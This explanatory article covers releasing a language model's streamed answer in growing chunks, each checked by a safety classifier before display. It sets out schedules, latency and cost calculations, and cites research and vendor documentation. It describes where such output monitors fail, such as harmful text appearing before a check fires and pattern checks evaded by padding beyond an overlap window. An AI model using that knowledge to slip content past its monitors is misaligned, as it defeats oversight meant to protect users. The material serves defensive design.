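# Releasing a language model's answer in growing chunks, each checked by a classifier before display

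## Why is it hard to check an answer that appears as it is written?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT usually show an answer while the language model is still writing it. Most companies that run chatbots also use software to check answers for harmful material, such as working instructions for a weapon. This check works best on a finished answer, but by the time the answer is finished, the reader has read most of it. Releasing the answer in growing chunks is one attempt at a compromise. The system holds back a short opening piece, checks it, shows it, and then does the same with longer and longer pieces.

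### Writing and streaming

A language model writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words but can also be punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes how probable each possible next token is, given the user's request and everything it has written so far, then draws one and adds it to the text. In *SentGuard*, a system that checks answers sentence by sentence, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write this as y_t ~ p(· | x, y_<t), where y_t is token number t, x is the request and y_<t is all the earlier tokens. The text written so far in the current answer is the prefix. An early check can cover only the prefix, because the model has not yet written the rest of the answer. The same prefix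 can also continue in quite different ways, because the model draws each token from a probability distribution.

Streaming means showing the answer piece by piece while the model is still writing. By default, OpenAI's models generate the entire output before any of it is sent, so developers who build on them have to turn streaming on. In a sample from OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, a joke about atoms arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", and so on.

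Products stream because people dislike waiting. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, a model needs a little over six seconds to write a 310-token answer, or about 230 words. Without streaming, the reader looks at an empty screen until the answer is finished. OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, a guide for developers, ranks streaming as the single most effective way to make users wait less and puts the remaining wait at a second or less. Part of the benefit is psychological, but readers also finish sooner because they can read while the model writes.

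Engineers often measure "time to first token", which Anthropic's *Reducing latency* defines as the time from sending the prompt until the model generates the first token of its response. The useful measure here is time to first text, the wait a reader notices between sending a request and seeing the first words of the answer. Any check before display adds to time to first text but does not change time to first token. Reasoning models widen the gap between the two measures further because they write tokens for internal use before they begin the visible answer.

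### What a safety classifier does

Many systems check the user's request, but that is not enough. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, a classifier for streamed answers, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is, whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into a recipe for synthesising it. Nothing in the question shows that this will happen. The model may also have read web pages or documents that the user didn't write, and somebody may have planted instructions in them.

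A second piece of software, called a classifier, reads the answer. Here, a classifier is a model or a set of rules that scores text for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a Google teaching page, illustrates thresholds with a spam filter that gives one email a score of 0.99 and another a score of 0.51. Both emails go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

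A classifier can miss harmful text or raise a false alarm by flagging harmless text. (The technical literature mostly calls these errors false negatives and false positives.) Raising the score threshold for flagging text generally produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. A single threshold can avoid both errors only if the scores of harmful and harmless texts separate cleanly, which they rarely do with real text.

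OpenAI offers developers a classifier of this kind. It returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, including harassment, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger the flag if it discusses the harmful thing being refused, and tells developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than to block text automatically.

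The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and companies sometimes accept very many false alarms. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model, because it reasoned that one miss in this field could be catastrophic. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier then cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic deliberately kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks content that is very likely harmless.

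### Why a part is harder to judge than the whole

All of this applies to any text, but streaming an answer also means choosing when to check it. Waiting gives the classifier more text to judge but delays the answer for the reader.

An unfinished answer is hard to check because the classifier needs context. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, call a check on the complete answer full detection and a check on an unfinished one partial detection. They point out that developers have often used classifiers built for full detection for partial detection. Such a classifier has learned from complete texts, so it treats a fragment as a complete answer. It works better when it has more of the answer, so it tends to stop harmful answers late.

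Better training can help, but part of the difficulty is that the start of an answer may not show whether the rest will be harmful. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. A classifier that flags these words will cut off many harmless chemistry explanations, but if it passes them, the next sentence may be the first step of the procedure. A harmful answer can also start harmlessly, as when it declines to help and then explains how people generally do it.

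Lenin and colleagues conclude that streaming adds two errors to the usual false positives and false negatives. In one, the classifier flags the start of an answer that would have stayed harmless. In the other, it correctly flags a harmful answer, but only after the reader has seen the harmful part. An ordinary accuracy test would count that second case as a success. According to *FreoStream* (2026), classifiers overblock sensitive but harmless material and resist jailbreaks (requests written to trick a model into misbehaving) poorly because they lack the tokens still to come.

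In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict harm, scoring each prefix by how harmful its likely continuations are. A prefix such as "To build a bomb, first you must" can then get a high score before any instruction has appeared. Prediction cannot settle ambiguous cases, though. If half the likely continuations of a prefix are harmless, a system that stops there will cut off harmless answers, and a system that continues will sometimes display harmful ones.

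A classifier can get more context by waiting for more of the answer, but streaming is meant to avoid that delay. The system also can't fix a mistake by deleting text after showing it, because the reader may already have read it, copied it or taken a screenshot.

### Three ways to handle the conflict

Suppose the answer to the earlier pesticide question is 310 tokens long. The first 200 tokens are harmless, and the synthesis recipe begins at token 201. Suppose also that the classifier recognises the recipe once it has enough of the text.

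The safest course is to hold the whole answer until the classifier has checked it. The reader of the pesticide answer waits a little over six seconds, plus the time for the check, and then sees a refusal. Harmful text reaches the reader only if the classifier misses it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for a software package that adds checks to AI products, describes this as the default and recommends it where assurance matters most. Everyone has to wait, including the great majority of people whose answers are harmless, and the wait grows with the length of the answer. At the same assumed speed, a reader would wait a minute for an answer of 3,000 tokens.

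The fastest option is display-first release, in which the system shows tokens at once and checks them afterwards. OpenAI's package also offers this, with the checks running alongside the stream, and comes with a warning that violating content may briefly appear before they trigger. How long it appears depends on when the check runs. If the classifier reads only the finished pesticide answer, all 110 harmful tokens, about 80 words, are on the screen before it starts. The same happens when a developer streams an answer from OpenAI's models and requests moderation scores with it, because the scores arrive only after the full output.

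In January 2025, users saw the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek delete an answer it had begun to display. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported that when someone asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began to type out information about the 1989 massacre, then replaced it with a stock apology. The aim was political censorship, and Meyer describes what users saw rather than the software behind it. The example still shows that deletion can come too late, because users had read enough to report what was removed.

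An option between these two is to split the answer into chunks, which are runs of consecutive tokens that the system holds, checks and releases together. Under gated release, the system shows a chunk only after the classifier has passed it. The reader of the pesticide answer sees some or all of the harmless opening, but never the chunk in which the recipe becomes recognisable. When an answer needs moderation or translation before display, OpenAI recommends streaming it from the model to the developer's own server, which processes each chunk and sends it on. Amazon's cloud service for running language models also holds and checks chunks by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026).

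Gated release ensures only that the classifier checks every word before the reader sees it. The classifier can still miss problems, and a chunk that ends just before the words that would reveal a problem can pass because nothing in it looks wrong yet.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that interrupt an answer as it is being written. The response keeps the text written before the interruption and ends with a "refusal" marker. Developers then have to remove or rephrase the exchange that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals continue. A false alarm therefore leaves a reader who asked a harmless question with a partial answer, and they may have to start over.

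Yu and colleagues treat chunk length as a choice of when to call the classifier, ranging from after every token to only once at the end. For the pesticide answer, that means anywhere from 310 calls to one. Shorter chunks let the reader see the first words sooner, but they require more calls and give the classifier less text to judge each time. With a fixed chunk size, the system has to make the same compromise throughout the answer.

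Growing chunks are a form of gated release in which the compromise shifts as the answer goes on. The first chunk is small because the reader has nothing to look at until it arrives. Later chunks can be longer because the reader has text to read while the system holds the next one. With chunks of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens, five checks cover all 310 tokens of the pesticide answer, while fixed chunks of 10 would need 31 checks. The model writes the first chunk in a fifth of a second at the assumed speed. The recipe begins inside the last chunk, which runs from token 151 to token 310, so the classifier has the complete answer when it checks that chunk, and the reader has seen 150 harmless tokens.

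If the classifier reads the whole prefix at every check, as Yu and colleagues' does, it has all the earlier text whatever the chunk size. A larger chunk adds the text that follows a doubtful phrase, which often shows whether the phrase was innocent. The first chunk provides the least of this later text. Ten tokens are seven or eight words, about as many as "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", and the classifier has to pass or stop the answer using only those words and the user's request.

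## How does release in growing chunks work, step by step?

A system that releases an answer in growing chunks needs a buffer, which holds text that the reader can't see yet. It also needs a classifier and a rule for how large the next chunk should be. It then runs a short loop:

1. Start with an empty buffer and a small chunk size, such as 10 tokens.
2. Put each token the model writes into the buffer, without showing it, until the buffer holds a full chunk or the model finishes the answer.
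3. Call the classifier.
4. If the score is below the threshold, show the chunk and empty the buffer. Otherwise, keep the chunk hidden and stop the answer.
5. If the model has finished, end here. If not, enlarge the chunk size and go back to step 2.

Only step 5, which enlarges the chunk, is unusual. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, a guide to a software package that adds checks to chatbots, describes the same loop with a fixed chunk size, 200 tokens by default. The package normally shows each chunk before checking it, so developers have to switch on checking before display. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer*, a separate component holds the rule for grouping tokens into chunks. A developer could therefore make the chunks grow by replacing that rule, without rebuilding the checks, although the package supplies only the fixed-size rule.

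The system has to check each chunk before releasing it, including the one that completes a harmful passage. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) points out that a monitor can find the right pattern and still fail if the system has already released the chunk that completed it. In Frost's version, the system adds the new chunk to the prefix, checks the result, and only then releases or withholds the chunk. A decision to withhold a chunk is final, so harmless text later in the answer can't undo it.

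Answers rarely end where a chunk does. Suppose a 600-token answer has been checked up to token 310. The next check in a doubling schedule comes after another 320 tokens, but the model stops after 290. Without the second condition in step 2, those 290 tokens would never leave the buffer, and a careless fix would release them unchecked. In Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs*, developers mark the final segment of each answer when they send it for checking.

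The classifier can also crash or take too long. *How do you apply a guardrail to a response*, a guide from Akka, which sells such checks, treats an error or timeout in a required check as a block. If the system instead released text when the classifier failed to reply, an overloaded server would let text through unchecked.

### Schedules and growth rules

Yu and colleagues describe the timing of checks with what they call an invocation schedule, a list of the token positions at which the system calls the classifier:

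Γ = (γ_1, γ_2, …, γ_K), where 1 ≤ γ_1 < γ_2 < … < γ_K ≤ T

Here T is the length of the finished answer in tokens, K is the number of classifier calls and γ_k is the position of the kth call. Whether the system checks at a given moment can depend only on the request and the text so far. For example, it can't schedule a check for ten tokens before the end, because the answer's final length is not yet known.

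In this notation, checking every token is written (1, 2, …, T) and checking only the finished answer is (T). In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the system immediately forwards every token to a classifier, which labels it safe, unsafe or controversial. Yu and colleagues place their checks at the ends of sentences, so the positions depend on what the model writes.

A growing schedule also lies between the extremes, but the system can set its positions in advance. If c_k is the size of chunk number k, the checks come at γ_k = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_k, and the last check moves forward to T if the model stops early. The sizes can grow in several ways:

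- **Fixed increment:** c_k = a + (k − 1)d, where a is the first chunk size and d is the number of tokens added each time. With a and d both 10, the chunks are 10, 20, 30, 40 and so on.
- **Doubling:** c_k = a × 2^(k−1). Starting from 10, the chunks are 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and so on.
- **Doubling up to a cap:** c_k is the smaller of a × 2^(k−1) and a maximum m. With a cap of 160, the chunks are 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 160 and so on.

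With doubling, each new chunk is slightly larger than everything the reader has already seen. That works well early in an answer, but the eighth chunk would be 1,280 tokens, or nearly 1,000 words, and the reader would see nothing new until the model had written all of it. Capping the chunk size prevents this but requires more checks on long answers. If each chunk is instead larger than the last by a fixed number of tokens, the chunks grow more gradually and never need such an abrupt limit, although they also keep growing for as long as the answer continues.

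Some text-to-speech services already use growing chunks. Their software sounds better when it has more text to work from, but the listener hears nothing until it has enough to begin. ElevenLabs' *Generate audio in real-time* gives default thresholds of 120, 160, 250 and 290 characters for successive pieces of audio. KugelAudio starts at 5 characters, continues with 80, 150 and 250, and then stays at 250 as a cap. Neither service is checking for harm, but both use growing chunks to balance a quick start against enough context, as checked release of a model's answer does.

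Kavumba and colleagues used a similar pattern when they trained their harm-predicting classifier. In datasets with longer answers, they labelled prefixes densely near the beginning and more sparsely afterwards. To label a prefix, they had other models write several possible continuations and scored each one, which took a lot of computation for long answers. They labelled later prefixes sparsely to reduce that computation, so this isn't evidence that sparse checks are safe later in an answer.

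### The example schedule on a 310-token answer

A harmless 310-token answer goes through the loop five times, in chunks of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens. In this example, the classifier processes the whole prefix again at each check and reuses nothing from the previous check.

| Check | New tokens held back | Tokens the classifier reads | Running total read | On the reader's screen after the check |
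|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 11–30 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 31–70 | 70 | 110 | 70 |
| 4 | 71–150 | 150 | 260 | 150 |
| 5 | 151–310 | 310 | 570 | 310 |

The classifier reads 570 tokens in all. With fixed chunks of 10 tokens, it would read 10 + 20 + 30 + … + 310 = 4,960 tokens, almost nine times as many.

### What the classifier reads at each check

The developer also has to decide how much text the classifier gets at each check. Sending only the new chunk takes the least computation. Alibaba Cloud offers this as one of two methods, in which the application waits for a set number of characters to build up and sends just those. The classifier then reads each of the 310 tokens once, whatever the schedule. However, it can't use the previous chunk to interpret a phrase in the current one, so it may miss harmful content split between them.

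The system can also send the new chunk with a little of the text before it. NVIDIA's package carries over the last 50 tokens by default, and Alibaba Cloud's other method sends a sliding window of the most recent text. With a 50-token overlap, the classifier would read 450 tokens in the example schedule and 1,710 with fixed chunks of 10. It would read more with the fixed chunks because most of those checks send 50 old tokens with only 10 new ones.

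Some harmful material won't fit in any fixed overlap. Frost studied rules that look for text patterns, including those that begin with one phrase and end with another on the same line, with any amount of text between them. Someone can always put more text between the two phrases than the developer's chosen overlap can hold. A checker given only the overlap will then no longer have the opening phrase when the closing one arrives.

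Rereading the whole prefix, as Yu and colleagues do, avoids this problem but takes more computation. Chen (2024), in *How we rewrote LLM Streaming to deal with validation failures*, says the company Guardrails AI used to do this. As chunks A, B and C arrived, its software checked A, then AB, then ABC. The company found this expensive and slow, so it changed the software to let each checker specify how much context it needed. Chen's examples are a check for personal information, which rarely needs more than a sentence, and a check for politeness, which may need more because of sarcasm. Similarly, a patent document, *Synchronous and asynchronous content filtering*, gives a profanity detector 5 tokens and a factual-accuracy detector 20.

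For a general safety classifier, it is hard to say in advance how much context is enough, so the whole prefix is the natural choice if the system can afford it. Growing chunks make it much more affordable. Suppose an answer has n tokens and the chunks have a fixed size c that divides n evenly. The number of checks is n/c, and the total number of tokens read is

c + 2c + 3c + … + n = n(n + c) / 2c

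The total depends on n squared, so an answer twice as long costs about four times as much to check. With doubling from a first chunk of size a, an answer that ends exactly after k chunks has n = a(2^k − 1) tokens, and the classifier reads

2n − ak

tokens in total. For the example schedule, this is 620 − 50 = 570. The total stays below 2n because each prefix is less than half as long as the next one, so all the earlier prefixes together are shorter than the final one. If the answer ends just after a check, the classifier has to read nearly the same prefix again for the last few tokens, and the total can approach 3n.

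The next table compares the schedules on the 310-token answer and on one ten times as long. The figures are calculated from the definitions above, not measured on a working system. The two growing schedules with a stated step or cap start with a 10-token chunk, as plain doubling does.

| Schedule | Checks, 310 tokens | Tokens read, 310 tokens | Checks, 3,100 tokens | Tokens read, 3,100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
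| Every token | 310 | 48,205 | 3,100 | 4,806,550 |
| Fixed chunks of 10 | 31 | 4,960 | 310 | 482,050 |
| Growing by 10 each time | 8 | 1,150 | 25 | 29,100 |
| Doubling, capped at 160 | 5 | 570 | 23 | 33,420 |
| Doubling, no cap | 5 | 570 | 9 | 8,120 |
| Finished answer only | 1 | 310 | 1 | 3,100 |

The cap doesn't affect the shorter answer. On the longer one, it more than doubles the number of checks and quadruples the amount of text the classifier reads, because once the chunks stop growing, that amount again grows with the square of the answer's length. The classifier still reads about a fourteenth of what it would with fixed chunks of 10.

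These totals leave out the user's request and the classifier's instructions, which the classifier also needs at every check. In a speed test by Lenin and colleagues, the request and instructions together came to 512 tokens. A classifier that stored nothing between checks would reread those tokens each time, raising the total for the 310-token answer to 3,130 tokens with the example schedule and 20,832 with fixed chunks of 10. On short answers, then, most of the saving can come from making fewer checks.

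### What caching changes

The classifier doesn't have to start from the beginning each time. Many classifiers are language models that process text from left to right, so the result they compute for a token doesn't depend on later tokens. The system can cache those results and have the classifier process only the new chunk, while still taking the whole prefix into account. The classifier then processes 310 tokens for a 310-token answer under any schedule, instead of 570 under one and 4,960 under another.

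Lenin and colleagues' classifier reads the instructions and the request once, then takes in the answer token by token. Each step took about 22 milliseconds whether the answer was 128 or 1,024 tokens long. When the classifier handled 64 answers at once, it took 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer.

Caching avoids repeated reading, but some classifiers also write out their verdict in words, which takes time at every check. Lenin and colleagues' previous classifier did this. They replaced the written label with a score computed directly from the model's internal state, because writing a label after every token would have taken too much computation. Yu and colleagues' classifier writes its verdict first, so the system can act on it before the supporting details arrive. The verdict and details together are limited to 64 tokens, so five checks produce up to 320 tokens and 31 checks produce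 up to 1,984.

When the classifier is part of the model writing the answer, each check adds almost no computation. In *PGuard* (2026), the same computation that predicts the next token also provides a harm score for the text so far. Growing chunks would save little computation in this case. The remaining reason to use them would be to give the classifier more text before the system acts on a score.

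Saving results between chunks also takes work, which may not be worthwhile when chunks are large. Frost compared the two approaches for pattern-matching rules on a text of 16,384 characters. With 8-character chunks, rescanning the whole prefix took about 770 milliseconds, while a program that kept its state between chunks took 38. With 512-character chunks, rescanning took 12 milliseconds and keeping state took 29. At the usual estimate of four characters per token, 512 characters is about 128 tokens, and the fifth chunk of the example schedule is already larger. Frost tested fixed-size chunks and simple patterns on one machine, so the chunk size at which rescanning becomes faster could be very different for a language-model classifier.

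### Blocking and overlapped checking

While the classifier checks a chunk, the model can either pause until the check finishes (blocking) or keep writing the next chunk into the buffer (overlapped checking). Both work with gated release, because the reader sees neither the chunk under review nor the one the model is writing.

Yu and colleagues compared blocking with overlapped checking by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with a classifier that took 36 milliseconds per call. Blocking added all 16 calls to the total time, or 576 milliseconds. Overlapped checking added only 36 milliseconds at writing speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second, because the model took longer to write each chunk than the classifier took to check the previous one. Only the final check caused a delay, since the model had no more text to write during it.

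Overlap hides a check's delay only if the classifier finishes before the model has written the next chunk. Growing chunks make this easier as the answer goes on, since each takes longer to write than the last. The classifier also needs more time to reread a longer prefix, but a model usually reads text much faster than it writes it. Overlap can't shorten the wait for the first check, because the reader has nothing on screen until it finishes.

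The drawback is that if the classifier flags a chunk, the system must also discard whatever the model has written of the next one. The system also has to keep the two chunks separate in the buffer, or it could release unchecked text from the second when the first passes.

### What can follow a flag

The simplest response to a failed check is to stop the answer. NVIDIA's package sends an error message and closes the stream, and Akka ends the answer with a stated reason. The reader keeps the chunks that passed.

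Suppose the fifth check flags the pesticide answer from the previous section, in which the recipe begins at token 201. The system discards tokens 151 to 310, including 50 harmless ones, but the model has already written 110 tokens of the recipe. With fixed chunks of 10, the system could have stopped it soon after token 210. Yu and colleagues found that early stopping saved an average of between 64 and 451 tokens per harmful answer across five test datasets. Growing chunks lose part of that saving when an answer turns harmful late.

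The system can instead replace the text. Alibaba Cloud advises developers to stop the model, then either withdraw the harmful text already on the screen or replace it with a prepared reply. With gated release, the flagged chunk never appears, so the system only has to add a refusal in its place. The result can still look odd if the refusal follows, say, three paragraphs of explanation.

Regenerating the chunk can give the reader a more useful answer. The system discards the flagged chunk and has the model write again from the last released token. A plain retry may well produce harmful text again, because the request and the text before the harmful passage haven't changed. Yu and colleagues suggest restricting the model to general, safety-oriented information from that point on, and *PGuard* also lists steering the model as an option. The new chunk needs its own check, and the reader waits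 in the meantime.

A single flag is enough to trigger each of these responses. Classifiers that score every token often wait for confirmation. Lenin and colleagues stop an answer when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70, and Li and colleagues let the operator choose how many flagged tokens are needed to stop it. Waiting adds almost no delay when the next score is one token away. In the example schedule, however, a doubtful verdict at token 150 could not be confirmed until token 310, so the system would have to hold back 240 tokens or release a suspicious chunk.

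Escalation means keeping the chunk hidden and sending it to a slower, more accurate checker, which gives a second opinion without waiting for more text. *PGuard* supports this by scoring all traffic with little compute and providing a separate reasoning model for whatever those scores flag. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) measured the delay for video, where the system also releases its output in chunks. The fast check took 1.8 milliseconds per chunk and the slow one 322. At one setting, a seven-chunk video waited for the slow check 0.44 times on average, which added 0.14 seconds. The slow checker can overturn false alarms, but it never receives a harmful chunk that the fast one has passed. A system that escalates can therefore set the fast classifier's threshold lower, so that it misses fewer harmful chunks and the slow checker clears the extra false alarms.

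## How does chunk size change the wait for the reader?

Under gated release, a reader may wait before any text appears, and again later if they finish the text on screen before the system releases more. The size of the first chunk determines the first wait, and the rate at which the chunks grow determines whether there are later ones. The results below for growing chunks are calculations, because nobody appears to have published timings of a working system that uses them.

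### The wait for the first words

The system can't show anything until the model has written the first chunk and the classifier has checked it. If the first chunk has c_1 tokens, the model writes v tokens a second and one check takes g seconds, then

time to first text = c_1/v + g

This leaves out network delays and the time the model needs before it starts writing, which are the same whatever the chunk size.

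If the model writes 80 tokens a second and a check takes 36 milliseconds, the average for Yu and colleagues' classifier, a first chunk of 10 tokens appears after about 0.16 seconds. A first chunk of 200 tokens, the default size in NVIDIA's package, appears after about 2.5 seconds. The model spends almost all of those 2.5 seconds writing, so a faster classifier would barely shorten the wait.

| First chunk | Wait at 20 tokens a second | Wait at 80 tokens a second | Wait at 320 tokens a second |
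|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.54 s | 0.16 s | 0.07 s |
| 50 tokens | 2.54 s | 0.66 s | 0.19 s |
| 200 tokens | 10.04 s | 2.54 s | 0.66 s |
| 310 tokens (the whole example answer) | 15.54 s | 3.91 s | 1.00 s |

Readers notice some of these differences more than others. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) draws on older research in which the experience of waiting changes at roughly 1 second and again at roughly 10. At 80 tokens a second, a first chunk of up to 77 tokens would appear within one second of the model starting to write. But readers also wait for the model to start, which can take up much or all of the first second. *DiSCo* (2025) puts the time to first token in current systems at anywhere from hundreds of milliseconds to over ten seconds. If the model takes half a second to start, a first chunk of up to 37 tokens would still appear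 within one second of the request.

A developer with a fast model could make the first chunk 30 tokens instead of 10. The reader would wait an extra quarter of a second, and the classifier would have three times as much text for its first check, when it has the least to judge.

Some developers can't choose a very small first chunk. In *Feature request*, a post on Google's developer forum, Leo_Smith asked for smaller pieces of streamed text from Gemini models to make a chat display smoother, and was told that Google's servers set the size dynamically for efficiency. A system built on such a stream has to wait for the provider's first piece, however large it is.

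The evidence is mixed on whether a longer wait makes an answer seem better. In a laboratory experiment by Tan and colleagues (2026), people who waited 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's first word rated its answers as more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds did. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe that experiment in *Worth the Wait?* but found no comparable benefit in ordinary use of compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Slower answers won no more votes, and each doubling of the time an answer took cut the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%.

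Most of that loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were around one to two minutes. Those waits run to the last word of the answer, so they don't measure the exact effect of a later first word. But they give little reason to worry about a delay of a tenth of a second in the first chunk.

### How fast the chunks can grow

Once the first chunk appears, the reader reads while the model keeps writing. Let r be the reading speed in tokens per second. Assume overlapped checking, where every check takes the same time g and finishes before the next chunk is ready. As before, γ_k is the position of the kth check, so γ_k tokens are on the screen after that check.

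Chunk number k + 1 appears once the model has written γ_{k+1} tokens and the classifier has checked them, which is at time γ_{k+1}/v + g. The reader began at time c_1/v + g and needs γ_k/r seconds to read everything up to the previous check. To avoid a gap, the new chunk has to appear before they finish:

γ_{k+1}/v + g ≤ c_1/v + g + γ_k/r

The check time g cancels, which leaves

γ_{k+1} ≤ c_1 + (v/r)γ_k

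For the second chunk this becomes c_2 ≤ (v/r)c_1, so it can be at most v/r times the size of the first. If every chunk is as large as the limit allows, each is v/r times the size of the one before. Doubling the chunk size each time is therefore safe whenever the model writes at least twice as fast as the person reads.

Five tokens a second is a reasonable round figure for reading speed. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about 5.3 tokens a second at three-quarters of a word per token. *DiSCo* gives 4 to 5 tokens a second for people aged 25 to 44. Text from language models may be slightly slower to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) predicted a longer reading time per word than for human writing, partly because the models use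 longer and rarer words.

If the model writes 80 tokens per second and the reader reads 5, v/r is 16. After a first chunk of 10 tokens, the second could have 160 and the third 2,560 without making the reader wait. The example schedule grows much more slowly, so each chunk arrives long before the reader needs it.

| Tokens in the chunk | Appears after | Reader needs it after | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
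| 1–10 | 0.16 s | – | – |
| 11–30 | 0.41 s | 2.16 s | 1.75 s |
| 31–70 | 0.91 s | 6.16 s | 5.25 s |
| 71–150 | 1.91 s | 14.16 s | 12.25 s |
| 151–310 | 3.91 s | 30.16 s | 26.25 s |

The whole answer appears in under four seconds, and the person needs about a minute to read it. As far as waiting is concerned, the system could release it in chunks of 10, 160 and 140 tokens, with three checks instead of five. With a fast model and an average reader, the wait is therefore no reason to prefer doubling the chunk size to increasing it much faster. The only reason to keep the middle chunks small would be any effect their size has on the classifier's errors.

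Engineers who schedule work on busy servers model readers in much the same way. *TokenFlow* (2025) assumes that a person starts at the first token, uses one token every 1/r seconds and has a worse experience whenever the next token isn't ready. According to *Andes* (2024), text that arrives more slowly than people read annoys them, but text that arrives faster than they read brings no further benefit. The growth limit depends on the assumption that outpacing the reader brings no benefit, which later user studies give some reason to doubt.

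### Slow models and fast readers

Reading speeds also vary widely around the average. In *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (Xiao and Yang, 2025), 200 people adjusted the speed of streamed passages until it felt comfortable. Six words a second was fast enough for 65% of them, and 13.2 was fast enough for 95%. These speeds are about 8 and 17.5 tokens a second, well above the average from Brysbaert's review. Some people probably like the text to run a little ahead of them, so a comfortable streaming speed may be faster than their reading speed, but it is still the more cautious figure for planning chunks.

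*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) puts skimming at two to four times average reading speed, or roughly 10 to 20 tokens a second. The next table shows how many times larger each chunk can be than the last without leaving the reader waiting.

| Tokens the person takes in each second | Model writes 10 a second | Model writes 20 a second | Model writes 80 a second |
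|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (average reading) | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 (comfortable for 65%) | 1.3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 17.5 (comfortable for 95%) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 20 (fast skimming) | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

Doubling the chunk size works for everyone in the table at 80 tokens a second, but fails for the fastest readers at 20. A factor below 1 means the person reads faster than the model writes and will run out of text under any schedule, even without checks.

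Ten tokens a second is slow but realistic. Kavumba and colleagues timed Llama3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, at 99.2 milliseconds per token on two data-centre processors. They used research software and expect commercial systems to be faster. Suppose a model writes 10 tokens a second, someone reads 8, and the system follows the example schedule. The reader finishes the first chunk and waits 0.75 seconds for the second. The later gaps last 1.5, 3 and 6 seconds, doubling as the chunks do. Fixed chunks of 10 tokens would leave no gaps.

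A low cap on chunk size removes most of this waiting. With chunks of 10, 20 and then 40 tokens for the rest of the answer, the same reader waits 0.75 seconds, then 1.5 seconds, and doesn't wait again. The 160-token cap from the previous section is too high for a model this slow. A system that measures its model's speed could set the cap to match, or stop enlarging the chunks when a busy server slows the model down.

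Some people don't read the answer as it appears. Someone who has asked for code may just want to copy the finished program, and Xiao and Yang leave code out of their study for that reason. For this person, only the wait for the last chunk matters. If the classifier keeps up, that chunk appears one check after the model stops writing, whatever the chunk sizes.

Spoken answers need a separate calculation. Brysbaert puts reading aloud at 183 words a minute, or about 4 tokens a second, and *A Lingering Question Addressed* describes silent reading as almost twice as fast as typical speech. Listeners get through text more slowly than readers, so the chunks could in principle grow faster. However, the formula leaves out the time the software needs to turn each chunk into sound. A late chunk also causes a silence that the listener can't fill by rereading the last sentence, so it would be sensible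 to stay further inside the limit for speech.

### When the classifier is slow

The growth limit is tighter if the model stops writing during each check. By the time chunk number k + 1 appears, the model has paused for k checks since the reader started, including the one on the new chunk. The limit becomes

γ_{k+1} ≤ c_1 + (v/r)γ_k − kgv

Here gv is the number of tokens the model could have written during one check. At 80 tokens a second and 36 milliseconds a check, that is about 3 tokens, so the largest possible second chunk falls from 160 tokens to 157. With a one-second check, it falls to 80. With a two-second check, no second chunk can arrive in time, because the average reader finishes the first 10 tokens in two seconds.

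Overlapped checking also has a limit, because delay builds up when the model writes chunks faster than the classifier can check them. In the latency test by Yu and colleagues described earlier, the added delay rose from 36 milliseconds to 102.5 when the writing speed went from 160 to 320 tokens a second. At the higher speed, the model wrote each 10-token chunk in about 31 milliseconds, but the classifier needed 36 to check it.

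Growing chunks would reduce the delay with both blocking and overlapped checking. For a 160-token answer, the length used in the test, the example schedule needs five checks, at tokens 10, 30, 70, 150 and 160. Blocking would add 180 milliseconds, compared with 576 for the test's 16 checks. Overlapped checking at 320 tokens a second would add about 41 milliseconds, because the larger chunks take much longer to write than to check.

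Yu and colleagues simulated the delay using the classifier's average time for every call, so their figures exclude network delay and queues of other users. The 576 milliseconds is the total of 16 pauses of 36 milliseconds each, which few people would notice in an answer that takes an average reader 32 seconds to read. Blocking with a classifier this fast is mainly a problem for software that needs the finished text quickly.

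Kavumba and colleagues judge whether a classifier can keep up by dividing the time it takes per decision by the time the writing model takes per token. If this ratio is below 1, the classifier finishes before the next token is ready. If it is between 1 and 2, a system that shows tokens while the classifier works will let roughly one more token through before it can act on a decision to block.

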